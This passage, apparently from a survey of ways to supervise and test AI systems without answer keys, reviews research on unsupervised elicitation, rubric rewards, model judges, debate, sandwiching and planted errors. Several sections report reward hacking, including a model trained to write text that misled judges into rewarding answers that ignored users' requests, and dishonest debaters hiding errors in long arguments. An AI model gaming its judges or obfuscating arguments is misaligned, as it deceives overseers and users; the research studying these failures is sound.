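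ICM can find only concepts that already stand out to the model. Wen and colleagues imagined someone who likes any poem that mentions the sun, and had the model judge which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing at this person's preferences, because the model's judgments of quality didn't depend on whether a poem mentioned the sun. People could notice that failure, but it would be harder to notice if a model asked to pick the better health policy had picked the more conventional one instead.

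### Stress tests on less convenient questions

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that earlier tests of unsupervised elicitation were too easy. Unsupervised elicitation means getting a model to report what it already knows without any external labels. In most earlier tests, truth was the most prominent difference between examples, true and false examples were about equally common, and the model could answer every question. The researchers built question sets without these advantages.

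The researchers compared CCS with several other probes and prompting methods, using Llama 3.1 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters. One probe was trained on an easy labelled task, comparing the sizes of numbers. They didn't run ICM. In the closest method they tested, the model labels some examples, is given those labels as worked examples, and labels the examples again, over several rounds. In earlier work, this method had produced labels about as accurate as ICM's with much less computation.

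**Misleading features.** The model had to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a school mathematics problem. The researchers picked one solution at random and added to the prompt that a professor favoured it. Most methods' scores fell by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution usually lowered scores by less than 5 points and a change of tense by less than 2, presumably because these stand out less to the model.

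Natural features caused more trouble. When the researchers asked whether political statements were factually correct, almost every method produced labels that matched the speaker's political leaning better than the facts. When they asked which online comments were sexually explicit, nearly all the methods produced labels that matched toxicity at least as closely as explicitness, although the prompt stated plainly what the researchers wanted. The researchers also tried a fix from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* on the professor problem, but it made no appreciable difference.

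**Unbalanced examples.** Someone looking for malicious computer commands will mostly have harmless ones to learn from. Canavan and colleagues tested the methods with training sets in which 50%, 99% or 100% of the command sequences were safe. They measured how often a method ranked a randomly chosen safe sequence above a malicious one, where guessing gives 0.5. With 99% or 100% safe examples, only the probe trained on comparing numbers exceeded 0.75, and only on the larger model, where it scored 0.87. It scored 0.67 on the smaller model. The balance of the training sets couldn't affect this probe because it didn't use them.

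CCS removes the effect of the words "Yes" and "No" by subtracting the average for each version, which suggests why the training set should balance correct and incorrect claims. If every claim is correct, every "Yes" version is true, and subtracting the average removes the effect of truth along with the effect of the word. CCS did much worse on mathematics solutions when all the training examples were correct. The researchers expected the same when all were wrong, but CCS then did about as well as on a balanced set, or better.

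**Unanswerable questions.** The last set mixed mathematics solutions with political claims with no objectively correct answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give the solutions very high or very low scores and the political claims scores near the middle. The researchers measured how much of the spread in scores came from mathematics. A share close to 100% is ideal, and 50% means the method was equally confident about both kinds of question. Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method got less than 60%, even when it ranked the mathematics solutions well.

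CCS had partly learned to tell mathematics from politics. A summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), also reports that after repeated labelling, the model marked all the politically liberal answers correct. Each round's labels served as examples for the next, so a political preference could come to look like a fact.

Canavan and colleagues also tried two remedies. They trained a probe on the CCS loss and the easy labelled task together, hoping that the labels would exclude irrelevant features. They also combined 128 or 256 probes, in case at least some of them tracked the truth. In one version, they gave more weight to probes that did well on the easy task. In another, they reversed the answers of any probe that disagreed with the rest on more than half of the examples.

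Both remedies sometimes helped, but nothing worked reliably on all three problems. One type of combined probe sorted the political statements by factual accuracy rather than political leaning, but it failed to separate sexual content from toxicity. The mixture of mathematics and politics was rather artificial, and the researchers didn't test methods that retrain the whole model, so ICM might do better than these results suggest. Their main warning is that these failures can go unnoticed. They found the errors by comparing the labels with known answers, which a developer wouldn't have on the questions where these methods are most useful.

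Long-range policy questions probably have all three problems. Text about these policies is full of expert opinion and political loyalty, most proposed reforms may fail, and some questions have no answer that the model could know.

### An exercise in Ancient Greek

Daniel Filan's *my unsupervised elicitation challenge*, posted in April 2026, asked people who knew no Ancient Greek to get Claude Opus 4.6 to correctly answer a fill-in-the-blanks exercise from his textbook. Filan had been learning the language for a week when he noticed the model's mistakes.

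The mistakes were in the accents, which change with the surrounding words. Opus 4.6 seemed to know the rules, since it could correct its errors when Filan gave fairly specific hints, and it used the right accents when it translated an English version of the passage into Greek. Filan received more than 20 entries, and none that used Opus 4.6 succeeded. Entrants told the model to check its work, or had it write many versions and pick the best. For some words, the model never produced the correct accent in the exercise, so a vote among its attempts could not have chosen it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent about $100 running AI agents on the problem and also failed.

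Agreement between models was no better a guide. One entrant generated answers with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, then asked Claude, ChatGPT and a second copy of Gemini to check them rigorously. The answers passed all three checks, although one word still lacked an accent.

This was a single exercise, and at least one person thought it unfair to expect the model to change the form of the words it put in the blanks. About a week after the challenge began, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which solved the exercise on the first attempt when it could reason before answering. Nobody had found a way to get the answers from the older model, and someone who could read Greek had to confirm that the newer model's answers were right.

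## Rewards from written criteria, model judges and debate

When all of a model's attempts share a mistake, a vote among them will repeat it. Developers can instead use a separate judge, usually another model. They can give this judge a list of what a good answer should contain, or have other models debate in front of it whether the answer is right.

### Scoring an answer against a rubric

A rubric is a written list of weighted criteria that a judge uses to score an answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Gunjal, Wang and colleagues at the data company Scale AI trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 medical questions and about as many science questions, each with its own rubric. They used OpenAI models to write the rubrics, which had seven or eight criteria on average, each labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.

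In one version of the method, a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, marks each criterion separately. If criterion j has weight wⱼ, and cⱼ is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 when it doesn't, then

reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

Essential criteria have a weight of 1, pitfalls 0.9, important criteria 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. An answer earns the weight of a pitfall by avoiding it.

One of the training questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood over the first four hours. The usual formula gives 780 units (milliequivalents), but the reference answer recommends starting with about 150, because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. Suppose a short answer recommends 150 units and explains this risk, without any calculation. A second answer applies the formula correctly but recommends all 780 units at once. A strict judge would mark them like this:

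| Criterion | Weight | Short, safe answer | Full-dose answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | 0 | 1 |
| Recommends about 150 units over four hours | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains why to correct only part of the problem at first | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| Shows the steps to 780, then notes the lower dose | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | 0 | 1 |
| Says the condition is severe and needs caution | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
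| Mentions the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward (points divided by 5.3) | | 0.49 | 0.32 |

The safe answer gets the higher reward, but a lenient judge could reverse the order. If the full-dose answer shows the steps to 780 and calls the condition severe, it half-meets two more criteria. A judge that gave it full credit for both would raise its reward to 0.51.

In the version that worked best, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues compared this with a judge that gave ratings without a rubric. Using the rubric raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with scoring criteria written by doctors, and by 7% on a set of graduate science questions. The science gain is smaller but easier to trust, because those questions have fixed answers, whereas GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards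 and graded the HealthBench answers.

The models that wrote the rubrics could see a reference answer to each question. In the bicarbonate rubric, the criterion about 150 units is the reference answer, so nobody could write such a criterion for an unanswered question. In a smaller HealthBench experiment, a model trained with rubrics based on reference answers scored 35.9%, one trained with rubrics written without them scored 32.0%, and one trained with ratings but no rubric scored 23.9%. Rubrics written without reference answers therefore gave about two-thirds of the gain over ratings alone.

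This is encouraging, but the models writing these rubrics probably already knew a lot about the relevant medicine. For a forecast of vaccine policy in 2056, a model could list the topics a careful answer should discuss, but not the conclusions it should reach.

### Gaming the judge and gaming the rubric

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small model with one judge and checked its answers with a panel of three stronger judges that took no part in training (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and measured what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

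With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. The reward kept rising while the panel's scores levelled off. With a stronger training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

The researchers sorted 53,447 of these mistaken credits by cause. In 36% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them, as the lenient judge did with the full-dose answer. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied or left out. In the other 29%, it accepted a related idea, or just the right topic, instead of the specific claim. The stronger judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions.

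A better judge can't make up for a rubric that leaves things out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three judges compare answers from the medical model trained with the stronger judge against those of the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. On seven-point scales, training had raised completeness by 1.1 points but lowered conciseness by 2.9, relevance by 1.1 and factual correctness by 0.9.

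The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, while less than 9% rewarded them for being correct or for leaving something out. A longer answer can earn more points for what it includes, and the trained model's answers grew longer and contained more false claims. It is much easier to list the facts an answer should mention than every way it could mislead. Gunjal's team had found that removing the pitfall criteria made no difference to their model's score, perhaps because the models writing them rarely predicted the mistakes that mattered.

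Judges without rubrics have their own biases, but a common one is a preference for long answers, which makes this panel's preference for the original model more convincing. The result also weakens the evidence from HealthBench, because about three-quarters of the scoring weight there is also for including things. The medical model trained with the stronger judge was still improving on HealthBench when training ended.

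These experiments can't show which weakness in a judge causes which behaviour, because real judges have many weaknesses. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore gave a judge known weaknesses. They added a bonus to its score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as self-praise, and separately tracked the score without the bonus. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, starting between steps 68 and 478. It usually learned to exploit a feature sooner if that feature already tended to appear in good answers, perhaps because training strengthened the feature and answer quality together. After medical training with the self-praise bonus, the model scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus.

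Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They had the model write answers while seeing the rubric, then compared how likely it was to write the same answers with and without the rubric. The gap shrinks as the model learns what the rubrics reward. With the weak judge, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the training reward kept rising. But the panel used the rubrics too, so a developer can use this sign to decide when to stop training, but not to check whether the rubrics reward the right things.

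### Leaving out criteria at random

A model gains most from a shortcut when every training step rewards it. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) therefore removed a random selection of each rubric's criteria at every step. They scored all attempts at a question on the same remaining criteria to keep the comparison fair. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then used full rubrics to grade the models' answers on separate tests.

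Without this change, the largest model, with 8 billion parameters, peaked at 67.5% on a science test and then got worse, averaging 50.4% between steps 400 and 600. With about half of the criteria removed at each step, it peaked at 69.8% and averaged 57.4% over the same steps. On a medical test, the average over those steps rose from 28.2% to 30.1%. Across three model sizes, the largest improvements were 3 points in medicine and 7 in science.

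The method slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. Stopping ordinary training at its peak would have produced a better science model than training with dropout for 600 steps. But finding the peak requires a better judge than the one supplying the rewards, and the stronger judge in this experiment cost at least 20 times as much to run.

Rubrics often contain criteria that reward the same thing, which weakens the effect of removing criteria at random. If two criteria reward a tidy structure and each has a 50% chance of removal, both disappear only 25% of the time. Yang and colleagues also tried grouping similar criteria and removing them together, which in this example removes the reward for tidiness 50% of the time. This gave better results than removing criteria one by one, in both subjects and at every model size.

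### Judges that reason before scoring

A judge that reasons about an answer before scoring it should be harder to fool. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, using GPT-OSS-120B as a "gold-standard" judge whose scores stood in for true quality. They trained smaller judges to predict its scores, which ranged from 0 to 9. Some of these judges gave a score immediately and others reasoned first. They then used each small judge to train models on ordinary user requests, and had the gold-standard judge grade the trained models' answers.

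Every model trained with a non-reasoning judge ended up gaming it. Most eventually received top scores from the judge used in training, while their scores from the gold-standard judge fell. Larger judges only delayed this. Rubrics written by the gold-standard judge didn't prevent it, although they brought the small judge's scores closer to the gold standard's.

Models trained with reasoning judges earned high marks from the gold-standard judge too. But when the researchers inspected about 100 examples from one of these models, based on Llama 3.1 8B, they found that it had learned to write text that consistently misled judges into giving high marks to answers that didn't do what the user had asked.

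The same model also scored 89.6% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, a widely used test in which a different judge, GPT-4.1, compares answers in pairs. Google's far more capable Gemini 2.5 scored 85.2%. Liu and colleagues rewrote the gold-standard judge's instructions several times to include warnings about the trick, but the judge still failed to detect it.

A judge's score on a fixed set of answers was a poor predictor of how well it worked in training. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the gold standard, the largest non-reasoning judge scored 87.8 and the smaller reasoning judge used to train the Llama model scored 85.9. A fixed set probably contains few of the strange answers that a model learns to produce when it is trained for high scores.

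The reasoning judges had also learned by copying the gold-standard judge's written reasoning. Reasoning judges trained without these examples to copy were as easy to game as the non-reasoning ones. This suggests that copying may have passed on the gold-standard judge's weaknesses as well as its skill, so that the same outputs fooled both the small judge and the large one.

These results make a second judge's approval weaker evidence than it seems. A panel of judges from several companies, like Mahmoud's, may be harder to fool, since both judges that the Llama model fooled came from OpenAI. But here people had to find the problem, and they could because it is easy to see when an answer ignores a simple request. A persuasive but mistaken policy analysis would be much harder to spot.

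### How a debate produces a reward

Someone who can't find an error may still recognise it once somebody else points it out. In a debate, two models argue about an answer and a weaker judge, human or machine, decides which one wins. The rewards are normally zero-sum, so each model has a reason to look for mistakes in the other's argument.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that proposes a large change to a program. A second model claims that one function returns the wrong value for a particular input. The first defends its code by tracing the function step by step, and the second disputes a single step, where the function calls a library of existing code. The first then cites the library's documentation, and the second objects that the company's live system runs a different version. The judge then only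 has to check which version is installed, without having to understand the whole change.

In a simpler form of debate, one model answers, another criticises the answer once, and a judge decides. DeepSeekMath-V2's training was similar in that one grader checked another's criticisms of a proof.

### When debate helps a weaker judge

The largest early test gave mixed results. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used nine sets of questions with two possible answers to compare debate to a judge answering alone and to "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer and the judge can question it. The researchers assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time.

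Debate beat consultancy on every set of questions. That is a weak test of debate, because a judge that hears both sides should do better than one that hears a single side, which is wrong half the time. Debate also clearly helped most judges do better than they did alone when the debaters could quote from an article that the judge couldn't see, but giving the judge the article helped more. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate brought little or no benefit over the judge answering alone.

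One finding was more promising for training. When the consultant chose its own answer, the judge was about as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one. With an opponent present, the judge rejected many more of the wrong answers, though it also rejected a few more of the right ones.

Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that a judge's accuracy is the wrong thing to measure if the aim is to train honest models. Current models usually argue for the right answer when they can choose, so a judge that believed everything would be accurate and would still give models no reason to be honest. They measure how much more a model earns by arguing for the truth:

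advantage of truth = ln(belief in an honest model) − ln(belief in a dishonest one)

Suppose a judge gives a lone consultant's answer a probability of 0.8 when it is true and 0.6 when it is false. The advantage of telling the truth is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or 0.29. In a debate where the judge also gives the true answer 0.8, the dishonest side gets 0.2, and the advantage rises to 1.39. A debater therefore has a much stronger incentive to be honest than the consultant does. In a small experiment with 100 school mathematics questions, debate gave truth a larger advantage than any other method tested.

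*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested current models on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A model proposed a solution, and the same model, acting as critic, said whether it agreed. Unlike in the 2024 study, neither side had to defend an assigned position. Each side then made two speeches. A weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and the speeches, and decided whether the solution was correct. For comparison, the proposer also defended its solution without a critic.

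The researchers averaged the judge's score for identifying correct solutions and its score for identifying wrong ones, so a judge that approves everything does badly. The table shows how many points the critic added.

| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (could be chance) |
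| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (could be chance) |
| Logic puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Logic puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, and this lower figure is probably the safer estimate. In the three successful pairings, the share of wrong solutions that the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of correct solutions it rejected hardly changed. Approving fewer wrong solutions matters for training because each such approval rewards the model for a mistake. Adding a second model that defended its own solution, rather than a critic, didn't produce the same benefit on the programming problems.

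In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judge also checked less of the work itself when a critic was present. In a sample of its correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B worked through the solution itself 67% to 82% of the time without a critic, but only 16% to 31% of the time with one. The rest of the time it mostly summarised what the two sides had said. Both problems appeared in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

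The second round of speeches added almost nothing. In the successful pairings, the judge reached the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time when given only the critic's opening statement. These results support asking for one independent criticism, but they provide little evidence for debates that narrow to a single point over several exchanges, as in Brown-Cohen's example.

Elasky and colleagues don't try to fully explain why their results were better than the 2024 results, since the models, tasks and rules all differed. Neither study trained a model on the judge's verdicts. Elasky's team recommends checking in advance that the critic is more accurate than the judge, but this check requires questions with known answers. A developer could run it on programming problems, but would then have to assume that the critic was also more accurate than the judge on a thirty-year forecast.

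### Arguments too long to refute

The main objection to debate is the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater builds an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. Barnes and Christiano, who were trying to make debate work, found that dishonest debaters could often do this in debates they ran around 2020 with human debaters and judges, which they describe in *Debate update*.

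Suppose a dishonest model defends a forecast with a chain of 1,000 assumptions, one of which is false. An honest opponent may know from other evidence that the conclusion is wrong, but not which assumption fails. If it challenges one at random, it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false one. The judge can't just take the opponent's word that there is a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest critic could then defeat any long, true argument by claiming the same thing.

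In the 2024 and 2026 experiments, the researchers hadn't trained the debaters to win debates, so the results are weak evidence of how often such arguments would appear if training rewarded models for winning.

One theoretical reply is to require debaters to write out the whole argument in steps that a person can judge. An honest debater can then win without enormous computing power. But in the software example, the first model would have to explain in advance how and why every piece of its code works. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that the version of an argument that people can judge may be far too long to write, even when the model's own version is short.

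Brown-Cohen and colleagues also narrow the debate to smaller claims, but they change which model has to find the flaw. One model, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and argue that it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. If the argument contains an error that neither model can locate, the estimator can give the smaller claims low probabilities. The prover loses because it can't show that any of these probabilities is unreasonable. The estimator doesn't need much more computation than the prover to do this.

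Some true arguments lose as well. Suppose a conclusion holds only if 100 independent claims are all true, and each claim is 99.9% likely. The conclusion is then about 90% likely. If the estimator puts each claim at 99%, the conclusion appears only 37% likely, although each estimate is off by less than one percentage point. The method therefore works only if the prover can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't depend on such small differences. The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and a version from July 2026 corrects this. The guarantee against false arguments holds only on average over many questions.

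*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives simpler debate rules with a guarantee that holds for each question. One model splits a claim into smaller ones. The other model can win by showing that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in a few of the smaller claims, or it can pick one of them to dispute further.

In their example, everyone agrees to accept a claim if most of the papers in a field are correct and support it. The first model cites two-thirds of the papers as meeting this standard. If the claim is false, no more than half really do, so at least a sixth of all the papers were wrongly cited, which is at least a quarter of those the model cited. An opponent that picks one cited paper at random has at least a 25% chance of exposing a false statement, and 17 independent picks raise this above 99%, however many papers there are. But if the first model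 cites only 50 of 99 papers, a single mistake could overturn the majority, and the opponent might have to check all 50. Under these rules, the first model loses if it relies on such a narrow margin.

The number of debates needed grows with each further level of splitting. If three levels each give a 25% chance of picking a false claim, one debate has a 1 in 64 chance of finding an error. About 293 debates are then needed to be 99% sure of finding one, whereas checking 99 smaller claims at every level would take 970,299 judgements.

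Li and colleagues prove that honesty is the best strategy for each model, whatever the other does. They also prove that no other rules can do substantially better if they use people only as a source of verdicts and assume nothing about how those verdicts relate to one another. To handle more delicate arguments, researchers will have to find some structure in how human verdicts relate.

The guarantee also assumes that people's final verdicts are correct, so it doesn't protect against mistakes that the judges share, like the physicists' belief in the aether. A debate about vaccine policy in 2056 might narrow to a claim about how much people will trust a new technology. If the judges share a mistaken view of that, the rewards will favour the model that agrees with them.

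## Testing a system when there is no answer key

A developer who has trained a model by any of these methods still needs to know whether its answers are good. On an ordinary test, a program compares the answers with an answer key. Nobody has a key for a thirty-year forecast or an open research problem, so researchers test the model on similar questions that they can score. They then have to judge how far the result applies to the questions they can't score.

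### Hiding the answers from the supervisors

In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed "sandwiching", a way to test methods for supervising a model that knows more than its supervisors. Researchers choose a subject where the model's ability lies between that of ordinary people and experts. In her example, people without medical training try to get a language model to give sound medical advice, without consulting doctors or medical texts. Once they believe they have succeeded, doctors grade the advice. A method that passes such tests in many subjects might also work on questions that no expert can grade.

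*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) tried a simplified version. Participants talked to an Anthropic model with 52 billion parameters but couldn't retrain it, and known answers to multiple-choice questions took the place of the experts. Some questions came from school, university and professional exams. Others were about short stories of around 5,000 words, and participants had five minutes for each, too little time to read the story. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

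| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People using the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Vote among people using the model | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People using the model did better than either the people or the model did alone, and they found sensible ways to catch its mistakes. Some asked about each possible answer in a new conversation to see whether the model contradicted itself. But participants were too confident. On exam questions where their combined vote reached the highest confidence level, 99%, they were right only 81% of the time. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible but false claims. Similarly, people in the delegation study adopted GPT-5-mini's suggestions without clearly getting better at rejecting bad ones.

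The experiment was easier than real supervision because participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they could find out which of their methods worked. The researchers also left out one of the five participants on each task because that person did better unaided than the model.

Sandwiching becomes harder to arrange as models improve, because it needs experts who are still clearly better than the model. Leading models mastered the exam questions from 2022 long ago. The method also treats the experts' answers as correct, even when they are wrong. In a physics test in 1880, for example, the experts would have failed any participant who got the model to say that the aether might not exist.

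### Waiting for research to finish

Researchers can also use problems that people solved after the model's training cutoff, much as developers split forecasting questions by date. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving an agent the notes, code and meeting records from the first part of a finished research project, then comparing its next steps with what the original researchers did. They also suggest having non-experts and agents work together on a solved problem, to see which ways of dividing and reviewing the work lead to the right result. Researchers can test weaker models with earlier cutoffs on more finished research, but the results may not apply to stronger models.

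*TastyBench* tests whether models can predict that an approach will pay off before anyone tries it. It ranks 200 papers published between January and March 2024 by how fast their citations grew, measured as the slope of a line fitted to each paper's running total. No expert has to grade the papers, but citations measure influence, and a mistaken paper can be influential. According to the paper, the measure favours improvements to algorithms that other researchers can reuse quickly. Current models were also probably trained on these papers and much of the later work that cites them.

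A commenter on *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* proposed comparing the content of ideas instead. The commenter's example was DiffPure, a defence for image-recognition systems that a later attack, DiffAttack, defeated. Researchers would ask models whose training ended just after DiffPure came out how best to attack it. An evaluator would then judge which model's proposal came closest to what worked. This tests research judgement more directly than citations do, but it penalises good ideas that nobody tried. Published papers also mostly report approaches that worked, so a model that always predicts success could look better than it is.

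All these tests depend on the model not having seen the results. A commenter on *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* suggested checking this by giving the model only a paper's title and authors and asking it to recall as many details as possible. Giving the same prompt to a model trained before the paper appeared shows how much of the apparent recall could be guessed from the title.

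### Planting errors

A supervisor of a system with no answer key needs to notice when its reasoning goes wrong. To test this, researchers can take work whose mistakes they already know and see who finds them. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, built five collections of long solutions for this purpose:

- **Mathematics and science:** GPT-4 inserted an error into each of 95 expert solutions, and the researchers checked and revised the result.
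- **Medicine:** GPT-4 answered 319 exam questions, chosen so that it got 80% of them wrong, and doctors described the faults in its reasoning.
- **Graduate science:** Experts reviewed GPT-4's misleading solutions to 191 questions and rewrote many of them to make the errors subtler.
- **Programming:** GPT-4 put a subtle bug into working programs, and the researchers ran tests to confirm that each program now failed.
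- **Law, surgery and Lojban:** Specialists marked every sentence of 452 model-written arguments. Lojban is an invented language with strict grammatical rules.

A judge had to say whether a solution was sound and, if it wasn't, name the error. The second task matters because a judge can reject a flawed solution for the wrong reason, and such a judge may fail on harder material. In graduate science, GPT-4o was about as good as the other leading models at telling sound solutions from flawed ones, but much worse at naming the errors.

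The doctor who served as the human comparison also struggled, recognising only 44% of the flawed medical answers as flawed and naming the right fault in 34% of the cases tested. Most of the models did better on both tasks. On Lojban, however, a human expert named 87% of the errors, far more than any model from early 2025 that the researchers tried.

The hardest task was to find the fault in an argument that reached the right conclusion about whether a program worked. Human annotators found it only 26% of the time, compared with 60% when the argument reached the wrong conclusion. People evidently use a wrong conclusion as a hint of an earlier error. A supervisor reading a forecast for 2056 gets no such hint, so 26% may be the more realistic figure for that case. However, Recchia and colleagues note that the low agreement among experts may also mean that some of these errors were ambiguous.

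Planted errors can also help estimate how many mistakes remain in real work. Suppose an editor hides 100 errors in a set of reports, and reviewers find 80 of them along with 40 mistakes that were already there. If reviewers catch both kinds equally often, there were 50 real mistakes, and 10 remain. If they catch real mistakes only half as often as planted ones, there were 100 real mistakes, and 60 remain. The estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble the real ones, and the test can't measure that resemblance. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own collections, since a model that is trying to deceive, or has learned to win debates, may make quite different errors.

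### Checking forecasts against one another

Suppose a forecaster gives event A a 60% chance, event B a 50% chance if A happens, and both together a 40% chance. If the first two numbers are right, the third should be 30%, since 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. At least one of the forecasts is therefore wrong, and we can tell this today even if the events are thirty years away. The test doesn't show which one is wrong, because either lowering the third forecast to 30% or raising the first to 80% would remove the contradiction.

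*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) measures the size of such a contradiction as the largest profit a trader could guarantee if the model's forecasts were prices in a betting market. In this market, a trader who moves the price of an event from p to p′ gets ln(p′/p) if the event happens and ln((1 − p′)/(1 − p)) if it doesn't, so one outcome brings a gain and the other a loss.

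In the example, suppose that bets on B are void if A doesn't happen. The trader does best by moving the price of A to 62.8%, the price of B given A to 55.5%, and the price of both to 34.8%. The results are as follows:

| What happens | From A | From B given A | From both | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | +0.045 | +0.104 | −0.138 | +0.011 |
| A but not B | +0.045 | −0.117 | +0.083 | +0.011 |
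| Not A | −0.072 | 0 | +0.083 | +0.011 |

The trader gains 0.011 in every case. The paper counts a set of forecasts as inconsistent if the guaranteed profit is 0.01 or more, so this forecaster narrowly fails. The measure is stricter for probabilities close to 0 or 1. A forecaster who gives an event 60% and its opposite 50% loses about 0.010, and the total is ten points too high. One who gives an event 1% and its opposite 95% loses 0.016, although the total is only four points too low.

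Forecasts can pass every consistency check and still be false. Two models that disagree about how often upheavals happen can each be consistent, but their thirty-year forecasts can't both be right. Training on consistency is also risky, because a model can learn to change a good forecast to fit two bad ones. Consistency checks are best for ruling forecasters out, since a forecaster that contradicts itself about 2056 has made a mistake somewhere, and we can detect that without waiting until 2056.

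### Asking questions that nobody has answered

In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) test models on real unanswered questions rather than substitutes for them. They began with about 3 million questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, and kept those that were at least two years old and had many views and votes but no answers. Language models then removed any that seemed vague, easy, impossible or a matter of opinion, and people chose 500 of the remaining 7,685. Most are about science and mathematics, but some are about history or identifying a half-remembered novel.

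A model can't have memorised answers that don't exist, though somebody may have solved a few of the questions elsewhere. The difficulty is scoring. Nie and colleagues use a screening program with three stages, and an answer must pass one stage to reach the next:

1. A model reads the answer, guesses what question it responds to, and compares the guess with the real question.
2. It looks for errors of fact, arithmetic and logic.
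3. It judges whether the answer is correct and complete.

The model repeats each judgement three times, and the answer has to pass every time. People then check the answers that get through.

The researchers tested several screening methods on 500 answers to hard exam questions with known solutions. Only about 65 of the answers were right. When they asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet whether each answer was correct, it approved about 445, of which 59 were right. That is 13%, the same share as among all the answers, so its approval didn't indicate whether an answer was right. The most precise method required two models to agree after all three stages. It approved about 40 answers, of which 16 (40%) were right, and rejected 49 of the 65 correct answers. Its overall accuracy was 85%, lower than the 87% a program would have scored by rejecting everything.

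Screening is likely to be least accurate on the hardest questions, where people need it most. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker that, without reference answers, rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems but under 1% of correct answers to the easiest quarter.

Screening also cannot reliably rank models. When Nie and colleagues compared five models under different screening methods, the ranking changed erratically, and four of the five came first under at least one method.

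The best model of mid-2025 produced answers that passed screening for 15% of the unsolved questions. Across all models, 144 questions had an answer that passed, and people managed to check 91 of them. They confirmed ten: six in mathematics and one each in physics, statistics, programming and old computers. Many of the rejected answers cited works that don't exist, which the screening had missed. These figures date from August 2025. No later analysis seems to have appeared, although the project's website invites experts to keep checking answers and displays the tally.

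A confirmed answer is unusually good evidence, because someone wanted the information and nobody had supplied it. But an answer that fails the screening may still be right, and an unchecked answer isn't evidence either way. Open theorems largely avoid these problems, because a proof checker such as Lean can screen the answers. AI agents have since proved results far more famous than any of these ten. For most other questions, progress on the test depends on how much time experts are willing to spend checking answers.

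### Ten measurable failures and 92 research proposals

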